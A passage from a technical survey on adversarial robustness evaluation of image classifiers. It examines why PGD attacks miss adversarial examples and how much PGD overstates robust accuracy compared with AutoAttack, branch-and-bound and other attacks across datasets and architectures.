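On a plateau, the loss is constant across a region, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction. The rounded pixel in the earlier example was on a plateau. An attacker can often escape a plateau with a different loss or a substitute gradient. These may not help at a true local maximum, where the gradient is correct and the attack has to pass through points with lower loss or start somewhere else.

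Suppose an attacker can change one pixel by s, measured as a fraction of the budget from −1 to 1. The negated margin follows straight lines between these points:

| s | −1 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated margin | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The negated margin has two peaks. The peak at s = 0.4 is nearer to the original image, but its value is −0.2, so the model still classifies the image correctly. The peak at s = −0.8 is past the decision boundary, and every s between −0.9 and −0.7 gives an adversarial example. BIM starts at s = 0, where the slope is positive, so it climbs to the peak at 0.4 and misses the adversarial examples. Extra steps don't help, and the loss is already the attacker's real objective.

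A random start does better. With small steps, any start between −1 and −0.2 leads to the farther peak. These starts, the peak's *basin of attraction*, make up 40% of the range, so one run succeeds 40% of the time and at least one of five succeeds 92% of the time. Guessing a value of s at random would succeed only 10% of the time, because the set of adversarial examples is a quarter as wide as the basin.

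Restarts become less effective when many coordinates must reach the right peak together. If ten pixels each behaved like this one and the attack needed all ten to reach the farther peak, about one run in 9,500 would succeed. Even with 10,000 runs, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all of them failed.

### The argument for PGD as a universal attack

A *first-order attack* uses the loss and its gradient, but not second derivatives or a search through the network's internal structure. The case that PGD can stand in for all such attacks has three parts:

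1. Runs of PGD from many random starts end at similar losses.
2. If much higher maxima exist, gradients are unlikely to lead an attack to them.
3. Other first-order attacks will therefore do little better than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD will withstand them too.

As evidence, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in the box for each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 test images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. They did this on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses fell within a narrow range, with no extreme outliers. In a related experiment with 20 runs per image, the loss rose in a similar way each time and soon levelled off.

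The runs didn't all end at the same peak. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The researchers compared this with the common belief that a network's training loss has many local minima of similar quality.

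They also tried other first-order attacks on their adversarially trained networks. On MNIST, with 40 steps and one run, accuracy was 93.2% under PGD with cross-entropy, 94.0% with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 92.7% under a targeted attack. On CIFAR-10, it was 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD and 46.8% under 30 steps with the Carlini–Wagner loss. These differences are small, as expected if the conjecture is true.

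They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher losses might exist, but drew an analogy with cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it. Similarly, a maximum that no gradient method can find would matter little if attackers had only gradient methods. This view became influential, and Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) repeated the belief that PGD is the strongest attack using first-order information in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*.

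### What the restarts can rule out

Because none of the 100,000 runs was an outlier, we can be fairly confident that the basins of much higher maxima cover less than about 0.003% of that image's box. If they covered more, the runs would have had at least a 95% chance of hitting one. This is good evidence that more random restarts wouldn't help much on those ten images.

It is much less informative about how large a region of adversarial examples could go unnoticed. An MNIST image has 784 coordinates, so a box half as wide in every coordinate takes up 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶, of the full box's volume. The basin that leads to a region of errors can be much larger than the region itself, but it may still be too small for random starts to find.

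The network can also give nearly the same output at all the random starts, even though they are very different points. Suppose the logits respond linearly and every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image has the same influence. Uniform noise then typically changes a logit by about 1% as much as the best perturbation in the box, because most of the small changes cancel. The measured distances between end points suggest that the runs don't all reach the same peak, but the runs could still all reach peaks of a similar kind and miss another kind.

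Runs that end with similar losses can still produce different predicted labels. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, running the attack 20 times instead of once lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, so on at least 2.8% of the images, some runs succeeded where another had failed. When an image is close to the decision boundary, a small difference in loss is enough to change the label.

The choice of loss is another problem for the conjecture. On the large CIFAR-100 network discussed earlier, PGD was more than four points stronger with DLR than with cross-entropy, even though both versions are first-order attacks. If the conjecture covers every attack that uses gradients, it is wrong about this network. A narrower version, limited to attacks that maximize the same loss, fits the results better, since PGD and APGD performed almost equally on this network with cross-entropy.

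The experiment also covered only two datasets, and only networks with ordinary or adversarial training. Some evidence suggests its findings extend to larger adversarially trained networks. Doldo and colleagues report that on ImageNet, PGD with a fixed step size typically gives a robust accuracy within one percentage point of that from RobustBench's set of attacks. But a defence can change the shape of the loss, and the same regularity may not hold when it does.

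### Counting the examples that PGD misses

Restarting PGD only compares its results with one another. To find out what PGD misses, researchers need a method that doesn't depend on climbing the loss. Croce and Hein (2018) note in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* that finding the smallest adversarial change is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. On small networks, though, exact methods often finish.

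Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with their complete verifier on MNIST. The table covers four networks of the same design, each trained to be easy to certify at the budget shown. The last column leaves out images that the network misclassified without an attack.

| Budget | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Share of vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
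| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |

At the largest budget, PGD missed adversarial examples for 976 of the 10,000 test images. It also missed about one in eight of the vulnerable images on a small network trained on PGD examples rather than for certification. At ε = 0.1, that network's robust accuracy was 90.97% under PGD, while its exact robust accuracy, computed by the verifier, was 90.26%.

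Tjeng and colleagues grouped images by the distance to their nearest adversarial example to see which ones PGD missed. PGD usually succeeded when that distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. They explain this by the size of the basins of attraction. If the nearest adversarial example is close to the original image, errors probably fill much of the ε-box and most starting points lead to one, but if it is barely inside the box, the errors may occupy a small corner with a small basin. They point out that someone could make a network look robust under PGD by training it to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the box.

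These misses may not all come from local maxima. An adversarial example near the edge of the box is also harder to reach if the steps are too short. Tjeng and colleagues measured the success rates with a single random start, so restarts would probably have found some of the missed examples.

A later study used much stronger gradient attacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, first ran three attacks on every test image:

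- PGD aimed at each wrong class in turn, with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts
- PGD with more varied starting points, also with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts
- AutoAttack

They then ran a verifier on the images that survived the attacks, and ran a new attack based on *branch and bound* on those the verifier couldn't prove robust.

The new attack searches over the on-off states of the network's ReLU units instead of the image's pixels. As in exact verification, fixing every unit as on or off makes the network linear, and linear programming then finds the worst allowed image for that pattern exactly. There are too many patterns to try them all, so the attack fixes a few units at a time and computes a lower bound on the margin for each partial pattern. If the bound is positive, no image with that partial pattern can be adversarial, and the attack discards it. It concentrates on the partial patterns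 with the lowest bounds.

A parallel search starts from near misses, which are images that PGD has brought close to the boundary. It compares which units are on or off for each image. For units that have the same setting in most near misses, it keeps the setting from one chosen near miss, and an exact solver chooses the rest. The solver can therefore reach a different on-off pattern without following a path of rising loss.

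| Network | Budget | Verifier proves robustness | Standard attacks succeed | Undecided | Branch and bound then succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 8,171 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 6,746 | 2,271 | 616 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 4,748 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 4,965 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 4,435 | 2,069 | 914 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 900 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 26 |

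Branch and bound broke 88 of the 3,200 undecided images, which lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.32 percentage points on any network. The standard attacks had already broken 13,430 images. They therefore missed between 0.7% of the vulnerable images, if none of the 3,112 still undecided are vulnerable, and 19%, if all of them are.

Poor local maxima are the most likely reason for the 88 misses. The PGD runs that each targeted one wrong class used differences between logits, so a mismatch between cross-entropy and the label can't explain their failure. They also used Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. Zhang and colleagues report that running PGD again from the near misses didn't help, but on MNIST B, adding the search around near misses to a basic version of branch and bound raised its successes from 6 to 31.

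On the images that no attack could break, branch and bound still reached smaller margins than the gradient attacks on all four networks compared. So even hundreds of long gradient runs often stopped short of the highest point in the box. This weakens the argument that the similar losses in the restart experiment show PGD has nearly reached the global maximum. The known effect on these networks is small, because few of the higher points changed the label.

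The improvement takes a lot of computing time. Successful branch-and-bound attacks took between 36 and 167 seconds on average, depending on the network, and the researchers allowed up to an hour per image. Their method is practical only for networks of roughly the size that verifiers can handle. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), those networks are still much smaller than the ones in everyday use, except in fields such as avionics, where engineers deliberately keep models small.

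Researchers can also create isolated maxima on purpose, as they did with the planted counterexamples mentioned earlier for testing verifiers. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes 26 networks with 206 such counterexamples. Its designers trained each network to give wrong answers at chosen points and correct, stable answers almost everywhere else, so that gradient attacks would find nothing. The networks include convolutional networks and vision transformers, with several activation functions. In the version described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every test case contains a counterexample, so a verifier that reports a proof of robustness almost certainly has a bug. Ladner and colleagues list a residual network among the 2026 models; the 2025 version had none. These networks show that hidden maxima can exist in several architectures,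 but not that ordinary training often produces them.

### Logit pairing

Some defences have produced hard-to-climb losses without anyone intending it. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed training a network to give similar logits to an image and its attacked version. The training loss is

L(x) + λ · D(z(x), z(x′)),

where L is the ordinary loss, x′ is the attacked image, z gives the logits, D measures the distance between them and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They reported that this raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet from 1.5%, for earlier adversarial training, to 27.9%. A network can lower the penalty by becoming robust. It can also lower it by making the training attack fail to find the perturbations that would change the logits.

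In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested a released network with the defence's own evaluation code. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. They also wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. With ε = 16/255, the attack produced its chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images, and the network labelled 0.6% correctly. When any wrong class counted as success, accuracy was 0.1%.

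Plots of the loss around individual images showed that logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier and lower near the original image. The attack climbed this surface more slowly than it did on an ordinary network but still succeeded. The 20-step attack had mostly run out of steps, so the result is better evidence of a slow climb than of inescapable local maxima. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released network but said in private correspondence that their published figures came from unreleased models.

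Restarts mattered much more in tests of two cheaper variants from the same proposal. *Clean logit pairing* makes the logits of different unaltered images similar, and *logit squeezing* penalises large logits. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own versions because no official ones were available. They attacked 1,000 MNIST images with ε = 0.3 and measured these accuracies:

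| Training method | 40 steps of 0.01, 1 run | 200 steps of about 0.2, 1 run | 200 steps of about 0.2, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial logit pairing alone | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

For logit squeezing, longer runs with larger steps lowered accuracy by about 32 points, and restarts lowered it by another 34. An evaluator who used the default settings would have reported robust accuracy of 70.6% for a network whose true figure is at most 5.0%. The final attack used up to two million gradients per image. On the adversarially trained network, the same 10,000 runs lowered accuracy by 4.7 points.

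The researchers also plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs on individual images for the clean-pairing network. On some images, only a few starting points led to a high loss. The earlier restart experiment found narrow distributions, but these results show that similar losses across runs aren't a general property of neural networks. Poor maxima may not be the only obstacle to attacking squeezed networks. Small logits also spread the probability more evenly among the classes, which can make cross-entropy a poor indicator of the predicted label. But restarts alone found most of the missing adversarial examples without changing the loss function.

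On Tiny ImageNet, the weak attack, ten steps of PGD, ranked the defences in the wrong order. Under it, a network fine-tuned with adversarial logit pairing had 31.8% accuracy, compared with 25.5% for adversarial training. After 100 runs of 400 larger steps, the figures were 3.6% and 16.3%. Adversarial logit pairing kept a small advantage in some MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests, so Mosbach and colleagues don't dismiss it entirely. They leave open whether that advantage is real robustness or another effect of a distorted loss.

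### Random networks, where one step is enough

Given all these obstacles, it may seem surprising that gradient attacks work so well on ordinary networks. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that for some networks there are no obstacles at the relevant distance. They studied functions of the form

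f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aⱼ ψ(wⱼ · x),

where k is the number of hidden units, ψ is the activation function, each wⱼ is a random vector of length about 1, and each aⱼ is randomly +1 or −1. The sign of f gives the class. The input has d coordinates and length √d.

When d is large, with high probability the size of f is at most about 1, the length of its gradient stays roughly constant as d grows, and the gradient changes very slowly. For a smooth activation function, moving a distance r changes the gradient by at most about r/√d, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

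Suppose an input has 3,072 coordinates, so √d is about 55. If f is 1 and its gradient has length 1, a step of length 1.5 against the gradient should bring f to −0.5. Curvature changes the result by at most about 1.5²/(2 × 55) ≈ 0.02, so the sign still flips. The step is less than 3% as long as the input. Over such distances the function is almost linear, so a local maximum can't stop the attack. Over distances comparable to the length of the input, the function may be much more complicated.

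The proof requires the number of hidden units to grow more slowly than exponentially with d. For ReLU units, it also requires somewhat more hidden units than inputs. In experiments with one hidden layer, a single step changed the sign for all 10,000 samples once d and k both exceeded 50. The same happened with up to six hidden layers, although deeper networks needed larger d and k. A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022), proves a similar result for two-layer networks with a wider range of activation functions.

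These theorems support the idea behind FGSM, that networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear. They help explain why the default PGD attack reduced the accuracy of Mosbach and colleagues' undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks to 0.0%. But the theorems apply to networks with random weights, and training changes the weights. Bubeck and colleagues note that theory has yet to explain why networks trained to resist one-step attacks can remain vulnerable to PGD. The near-linear picture is therefore least secure for the networks that people most want to evaluate, and the theorems don't support using PGD to certify a defence.

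### Diversified starts and momentum

Random noise changes the pixels a lot but the logits very little. *Output-diversified* starts, which Yusuke Tashiro and others proposed in 2020, vary the logits directly. Before each run, the attacker draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class. For the cat picture, the weights might be 0.2 for cat, −0.7 for dog and 0.9 for frog. A few gradient steps then increase the weighted sum of the logits, here mainly by raising the frog logit and lowering the dog logit. Ordinary PGD then starts from the resulting image. The next run uses new weights, so it may begin with a high dog logit instead.

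Zhang and colleagues used this method for one of their three initial attacks and to collect varied near misses for branch and bound. The method doesn't guarantee success, since the 88 images that branch and bound later broke had each survived 500 diversified starts. Their totals combine all the initial attacks, so they don't show how many of the images broken by diversified starts would have survived uniform starts.

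Momentum tries to carry a single run past a poor maximum. The best-known version, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients:

gₖ₊₁ = μgₖ + ∇L(xₖ) / ‖∇L(xₖ)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁)).

The denominator is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, so a steep part of the loss doesn't dominate the total. The number μ controls how much of the past total the attack keeps, and is commonly set to 1. With a single pixel and μ = 1, each uphill step adds 1 to the total and each downhill step subtracts 1. After five uphill steps, the search can continue through four steps of falling loss before it stops, so it can cross a small dip but not a wide valley. In the earlier example with two peaks, a search that starts at s = 0 swings back and forth over the nearer peak and never reaches the valley at −0.2. A random restart has a better chance of finding the other peak.

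MI-FGSM broke none of the 3,200 undecided images in the branch-and-bound study. This was a hard test, because every image had already survived AutoAttack and two sets of 500 PGD runs, and MI-FGSM spent only a fraction of a second on each image. Momentum added nothing after those attacks, but it might still help in a first attempt. The gradient-free Square Attack broke seven of the same images when the researchers ran it for more steps than usual.

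### Flat maxima in transfer attacks

In a *transfer attack*, the attacker creates an adversarial example on one network and uses it against another whose weights are unknown. The point of highest loss on the first network may be a poor choice if the high-loss region around it is narrow, because a small difference between the networks can restore the correct label. A broad region of high loss is more likely to overlap with errors on the second network. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* by adding a penalty for large gradients near the adversarial image. They created the images on one ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, and tried them on seven others. The penalty raised the average success rate by 5.3 percentage points for BIM and by 7.2 for MI-FGSM. Calculating the penalty exactly takes a lot of computation,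 so their final attack approximates it in each step by combining pairs of gradients at 20 random points around the current image.

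## How much PGD overstates robustness on different datasets and architectures

On most adversarially trained networks, PGD with cross-entropy overstates robust accuracy by one to six percentage points. On a few published defences the error exceeded 30 points, and on one it was 86. The training method seems to matter more than the dataset or the architecture, although few experiments have varied these separately.

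### The 2020 re-evaluation

When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, they ran it on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, 43 trained for an L∞ budget and six for an L2 budget. For 48 of the 49, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The introduction to their paper mentions two exceptions, but the results contain only one. The designers of that model had attacked it with 200 steps of a PGD variant from 180 starting points, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their result with far less computation.

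The median drop was 3.9 points, but most of the models fell into two groups. For 35 of them, the two results differed by less than seven points. Another 11 dropped by at least 23 points, and only three were in between. The largest drop was on an MNIST network, from a reported 64.25% to zero. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on defences with random components. Robust accuracy fell in all nine, and by more than ten points in seven.

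These drops reflect more than PGD's error, because each defence's designers had chosen their own attack and settings, and some had used only part of the test set. Croce and Hein also ran PGD themselves on the 43 L∞ models, which allows a fairer comparison. With cross-entropy loss, α = ε/4 and five runs of 100 steps, robust accuracy under PGD was a median of 3.2 points higher than under AutoAttack. The gap was less than nine points on 32 models and between 12.6 and 85.7 points on the other 11.

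They also repeated the PGD runs with the negated margin as the loss. Here are six of the 11 models with large gaps, with robust accuracy in per cent. All except the MNIST network classify CIFAR-10 images:

| Defence | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, negated margin | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative training loss | 85.73 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Alternative training loss plus adversarial training | 56.04 | 44.41 | 43.48 |
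| Kernelised manifold mapping (MNIST) | 20.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 58.24 | 55.90 | 34.22 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.10 | 65.86 | 26.93 |
| k-winners-take-all | 36.03 | 35.53 | 18.50 |

The new loss removed nearly all of the gap on four of the 11 models: the first three in the table and the neural-level-sets network, whose saturated logits had stalled cross-entropy. On the other seven, at least 14 points remained. Targeted APGD closed most of the remaining gap on six of those, ending within 4.3 points of AutoAttack. The gradients of those six models were therefore good enough to lead to most of the adversarial examples that plain PGD missed.

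The exception was k-winners-take-all, whose outputs jump when the image changes slightly. Its accuracy was 32.34% under targeted APGD and 20.44% under Square Attack. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack longer and with ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. AutoAttack's result of 18.50% was therefore probably about ten points too high.

### Measured gaps side by side

Later studies mostly tested models that researchers had already checked with AutoAttack. Doldo and colleagues compared 1,000-step PGD with the published RobustBench results for 12 such models. PGD came within one point of the published results on four of the five ImageNet models and within three points on all three CIFAR-10 models. On the four CIFAR-100 models, the gaps ranged from 3.85 to 6.21 points, calculated from the RobustBench leaderboard as it stood in April 2026.

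The table below combines these results with others. Every attack in the fourth column uses cross-entropy, and "5 × 100" means five runs of 100 steps. The first number in a WideResNet's name is its depth, and the second is its width as a multiple of an ordinary residual network's.

| Dataset | Model | ε | Attack and steps | Reference | Robust accuracy, attack → reference | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
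| MNIST | Mądry and colleagues' network | 0.3 | PGD, 5 × 100 | AutoAttack | 90.88 → 88.50 | 2.38 | Croce and Hein |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | PGD, 5 × 100 | AutoAttack | 44.83 → 44.04 | 0.79 | Croce and Hein |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10, Carmon2019 | 8/255 | PGD, 1,000 | AutoAttack | 62.01 → 59.53 | 2.48 | Doldo and colleagues; Croce and Hein |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34, standard adversarial training | 8/255 | PGD, 500 | AutoAttack | 43.45 → 41.30 | 2.15 | Liu and colleagues |
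| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34, MART | 8/255 | PGD, 500 | AutoAttack | 51.53 → 44.90 | 6.63 | Liu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | APGD, 100 | targeted APGD | 70.28 → 67.29 | 2.99 | Al-Najjar and Jelasity |
| SVHN | WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | APGD, 100 | targeted APGD | 68.27 → 64.02 | 4.25 | Al-Najjar and Jelasity |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | APGD, 100 | targeted APGD | 44.06 → 38.81 | 5.25 | Al-Najjar and Jelasity |
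| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 8/255 | PGD, 1,000 | AutoAttack | 48.19 → 42.67 | 5.52 | Doldo and colleagues; RobustBench |
| CIFAR-100 | XCiT-L12 (transformer) | 8/255 | PGD, 1,000 | AutoAttack | 38.93 → 35.08 | 3.85 | Doldo and colleagues; RobustBench |
| CIFAR-100 | two networks plus a mixing network | 8/255 | PGD, 1,000 | AutoAttack | 44.93 → 38.72 | 6.21 | Doldo and colleagues; RobustBench |
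| Tiny ImageNet | WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | APGD, 100 | targeted APGD | 37.43 → 31.28 | 6.15 | Al-Najjar and Jelasity |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 4/255 | PGD, 5 × 100 | AutoAttack | 31.4 → 27.6 | 3.8 | Croce and Hein |
| ImageNet | four of five models | 4/255 | PGD, 1,000 | AutoAttack | – | within 1 | Doldo and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Swin-L (transformer) | 8/255 | PGD, 100 | AutoAttack | 32.68 → 29.48 | 3.20 | Liu and colleagues |

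Targeted APGD is a weaker reference than AutoAttack, which includes it, but the two gave almost the same result on the large CIFAR-100 network discussed earlier.

Doldo and colleagues don't say which ImageNet model was the exception. It was most likely MixedNUTS, which combines the outputs of several networks. MixedNUTS kept 67.52% accuracy under PGD, eight points more than any other ImageNet model, and the model with the largest gap on CIFAR-100 also mixes networks.

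The one-point figure for ImageNet is also less precise than it looks. The number of steps Doldo and colleagues report implies that they attacked all 50,000 validation images, while the leaderboard's ImageNet results come from 5,000. For a model with about 58% robust accuracy, a random sample of 5,000 has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the real gap could be larger than one point on some of these models and close to zero on others.

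### Does the gap grow with the number of classes?

With more classes, cross-entropy has more room to rise without changing the label, so we might expect larger gaps on datasets with more of them. Al-Najjar and Jelasity provide the best test. They attacked WideResNet-28-10 networks from a single 2023 paper on four datasets, with the same budget and 100 steps of APGD. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and its classes are the ten digits. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

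| Dataset | Classes | No attack | Cross-entropy | DLR | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.44 | 70.28 | 68.23 | 67.29 |
| SVHN | 10 | 95.56 | 68.27 | 66.21 | 64.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 72.58 | 44.06 | 39.59 | 38.81 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 65.19 | 37.43 | 32.52 | 31.28 |

The gap between cross-entropy and targeted DLR rises from 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 to 4.3 on SVHN, 5.3 on CIFAR-100 and 6.2 on Tiny ImageNet. SVHN and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, so something besides the number of classes must also affect the gap. It may be larger on SVHN because more of the images are vulnerable, which gives a weak attack more chances to fail. Dividing each gap by the share of images that the targeted attack broke gives similar results for the two ten-class datasets, about 12% for CIFAR-10 and 13% for SVHN, and higher ones for CIFAR-100 (16%) and Tiny ImageNet (18%).

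Replacing cross-entropy with the DLR loss lowered robust accuracy by about two points on each ten-class dataset, but by 4.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny ImageNet. The remaining gap between ordinary and targeted DLR was 0.8 to 2.2 points and largest on SVHN. So the part of the error that grows with the number of classes comes mainly from cross-entropy.

Other training methods give a less regular pattern. In Croce and Hein's results, a WideResNet-28-10 pre-trained on other images had a gap of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 on CIFAR-100. But two networks from a paper on overfitting in adversarial training had a larger gap on CIFAR-10 (3.4 points) than on CIFAR-100 (1.6 points). The CIFAR-100 network was also much smaller, so the dataset wasn't the only difference.

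ImageNet is the clearest problem for a simple rule, because it has 1,000 classes and several models with very small gaps. The usual ImageNet budget is 4/255, half that of the other colour datasets, so perhaps the smaller box hides the effect. Liu and colleagues tested several budgets on ResNet-34 networks with standard adversarial training, which makes it possible to check. The table shows how many more images their SDM attack broke than PGD did, in percentage points:

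| Dataset | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.68 | 2.24 | 1.37 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.79 | 3.40 | 1.87 | 0.95 |

Halving the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 narrowed the gap a little on CIFAR-10 and widened it on CIFAR-100. If ImageNet networks behave similarly, the smaller budget can't explain gaps of less than one point. (The gaps shrink at large budgets because both attacks break almost every image.)

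The ImageNet results also vary. The ResNet-50 had a gap of 3.8 points at 4/255, although Croce and Hein measured it on only 1,000 images. More classes can therefore make cross-entropy a worse loss for networks that share a training method, but the number of classes alone is a poor predictor of PGD's error.

### Training methods

Liu and colleagues also varied the training method, using standard adversarial training, MART, HAT and LOAT, while keeping the architecture, dataset and attack settings the same. HAT adds helper examples to adversarial training to avoid pushing class boundaries further away than necessary. LOAT adds a penalty related to the Fisher–Rao norm, a measure of a network's complexity. PGD and SDM each took 500 steps with ε = 8/255. Each cell shows SDM's lead over PGD in percentage points, first for a ResNet-34 and then for a WideResNet-28-10. Mini-ImageNet is a 100-class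 subset of ImageNet.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.24 / 2.43 | 3.40 / 3.50 | 4.69 / 3.60 |
| MART | 5.96 / 7.09 | 5.36 / 5.07 | 5.49 / 6.45 |
| HAT | 6.01 / 5.87 | 6.21 / 4.92 | 5.56 / 5.59 |
| LOAT | 5.94 / 5.83 | 5.21 / 4.57 | 6.18 / 4.49 |

On CIFAR-10, PGD overstated robustness by about two points for standard adversarial training and about six or seven for the other methods. Changing the architecture changed this gap by at most 1.7 points. With standard training, the gap was larger on the two 100-class datasets than on CIFAR-10. The other three methods showed no consistent increase, which is further evidence against a simple rule based on the number of classes.

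As on the MART network discussed earlier, the choice of loss explains much of the gap between PGD and AutoAttack under HAT and LOAT. On the ResNet-34 networks for CIFAR-10, AutoAttack broke 6.3 percentage points more images than PGD under each method, and the Carlini–Wagner attack alone accounted for 59% of that gap under HAT and 66% under LOAT. APGD with cross-entropy improved on PGD by less than one point, so better step sizes alone did little to close the gap.

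A researcher who relied on PGD would have overestimated how much each new method improved on standard training. MART's robust accuracy was 8.1 points higher than standard training's under PGD, but only 3.6 points higher under AutoAttack. LOAT's advantage fell from 11.5 points to 7.3. The four methods ranked in the same order under both attacks.

PGD overstates the robustness of some older defences even more. Croce and Hein tested seven CIFAR-10 networks with the WideResNet-28-10 architecture and ε = 8/255. PGD gave a robust accuracy 2.2 to 3.2 points higher than AutoAttack did on three of them, and 30 to 42 points higher on the other four, which were trained with feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and two versions of bilateral adversarial training. All seven share an architecture, so architecture can't explain the large gaps.

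### Convolutional networks and transformers

When the training method stays the same, changing the size or design of a convolutional network has usually had little effect on how much PGD overstates robustness. For a defence that penalises curvature in the loss, Croce and Hein found an overstatement of 3.0 points on a ResNet-18 and 3.2 on a WideResNet-28-10. In Al-Najjar and Jelasity's experiments, moving from WideResNet-28-10 to the much larger WideResNet-70-16 changed the overstatement from 3.0 to 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 and from 5.3 to 5.4 on CIFAR-100.

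Comparisons with transformers are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues attacked five adversarially trained ImageNet models for 100 steps at ε = 8/255, twice the usual budget. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Type | PGD | SDM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | transformer | 9.13 | 7.73 | 1.40 |
| Swin-L | transformer | 32.68 | 29.69 | 2.99 |
| XCiT-L12 | transformer | 20.39 | 19.17 | 1.22 |
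| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 32.22 | 30.56 | 1.66 |
| RaWideResNet-101-2 | convolutional | 24.97 | 23.71 | 1.26 |

The largest and smallest gaps are both in transformers, with the two convolutional networks in between. The five models came from five papers with different training methods, so Swin-L's larger gap may have little to do with its architecture. SDM is also only one attack, and Liu and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on Swin-L because it took almost 112 hours on one graphics card, compared with about three hours for SDM.

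On CIFAR-100, the gap was 3.85 points for the XCiT-L12 transformer and 5.52 points for the WideResNet-70-16. This comparison mixes the effects of architecture and training data, because the RobustBench entry for the WideResNet lists 50 million additional synthetic images and the transformer's entry doesn't.

The closest to a controlled comparison is between two of Doldo and colleagues' ImageNet models, a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L from the same paper. PGD gave them robust accuracies of 58.15% and 59.27%. If neither was the unnamed exception, both were within one point of the published results, which suggests PGD can work about equally well on the two designs. But two networks can't establish a general rule, and a sampling error of 0.7 points could hide a difference between them. A better experiment would train several networks of each type on the same data with the same method and budget, then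 attack them all with more than one loss.

### Which models the leaderboard leaves out

The gaps on recent models are small partly because RobustBench leaves out models with random components or an optimisation loop, on which PGD is most likely to fail badly. It is therefore reasonable to expect a gap of one to six points for an ordinary adversarially trained network, but not for a new defence that works differently.

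AutoAttack can overstate robustness even for models that qualify. MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network to remove small variations in its internal features. According to RobustBench, adding it to the WideResNet-70-16 at the top of the CIFAR-100 leaderboard raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.67% to 44.78%. APGD with a substitute gradient for the added operation reduced the modified network's robust accuracy to 42.25%, slightly below the original network's 42.67%, so the apparent improvement came from AutoAttack's failure to find some adversarial examples.

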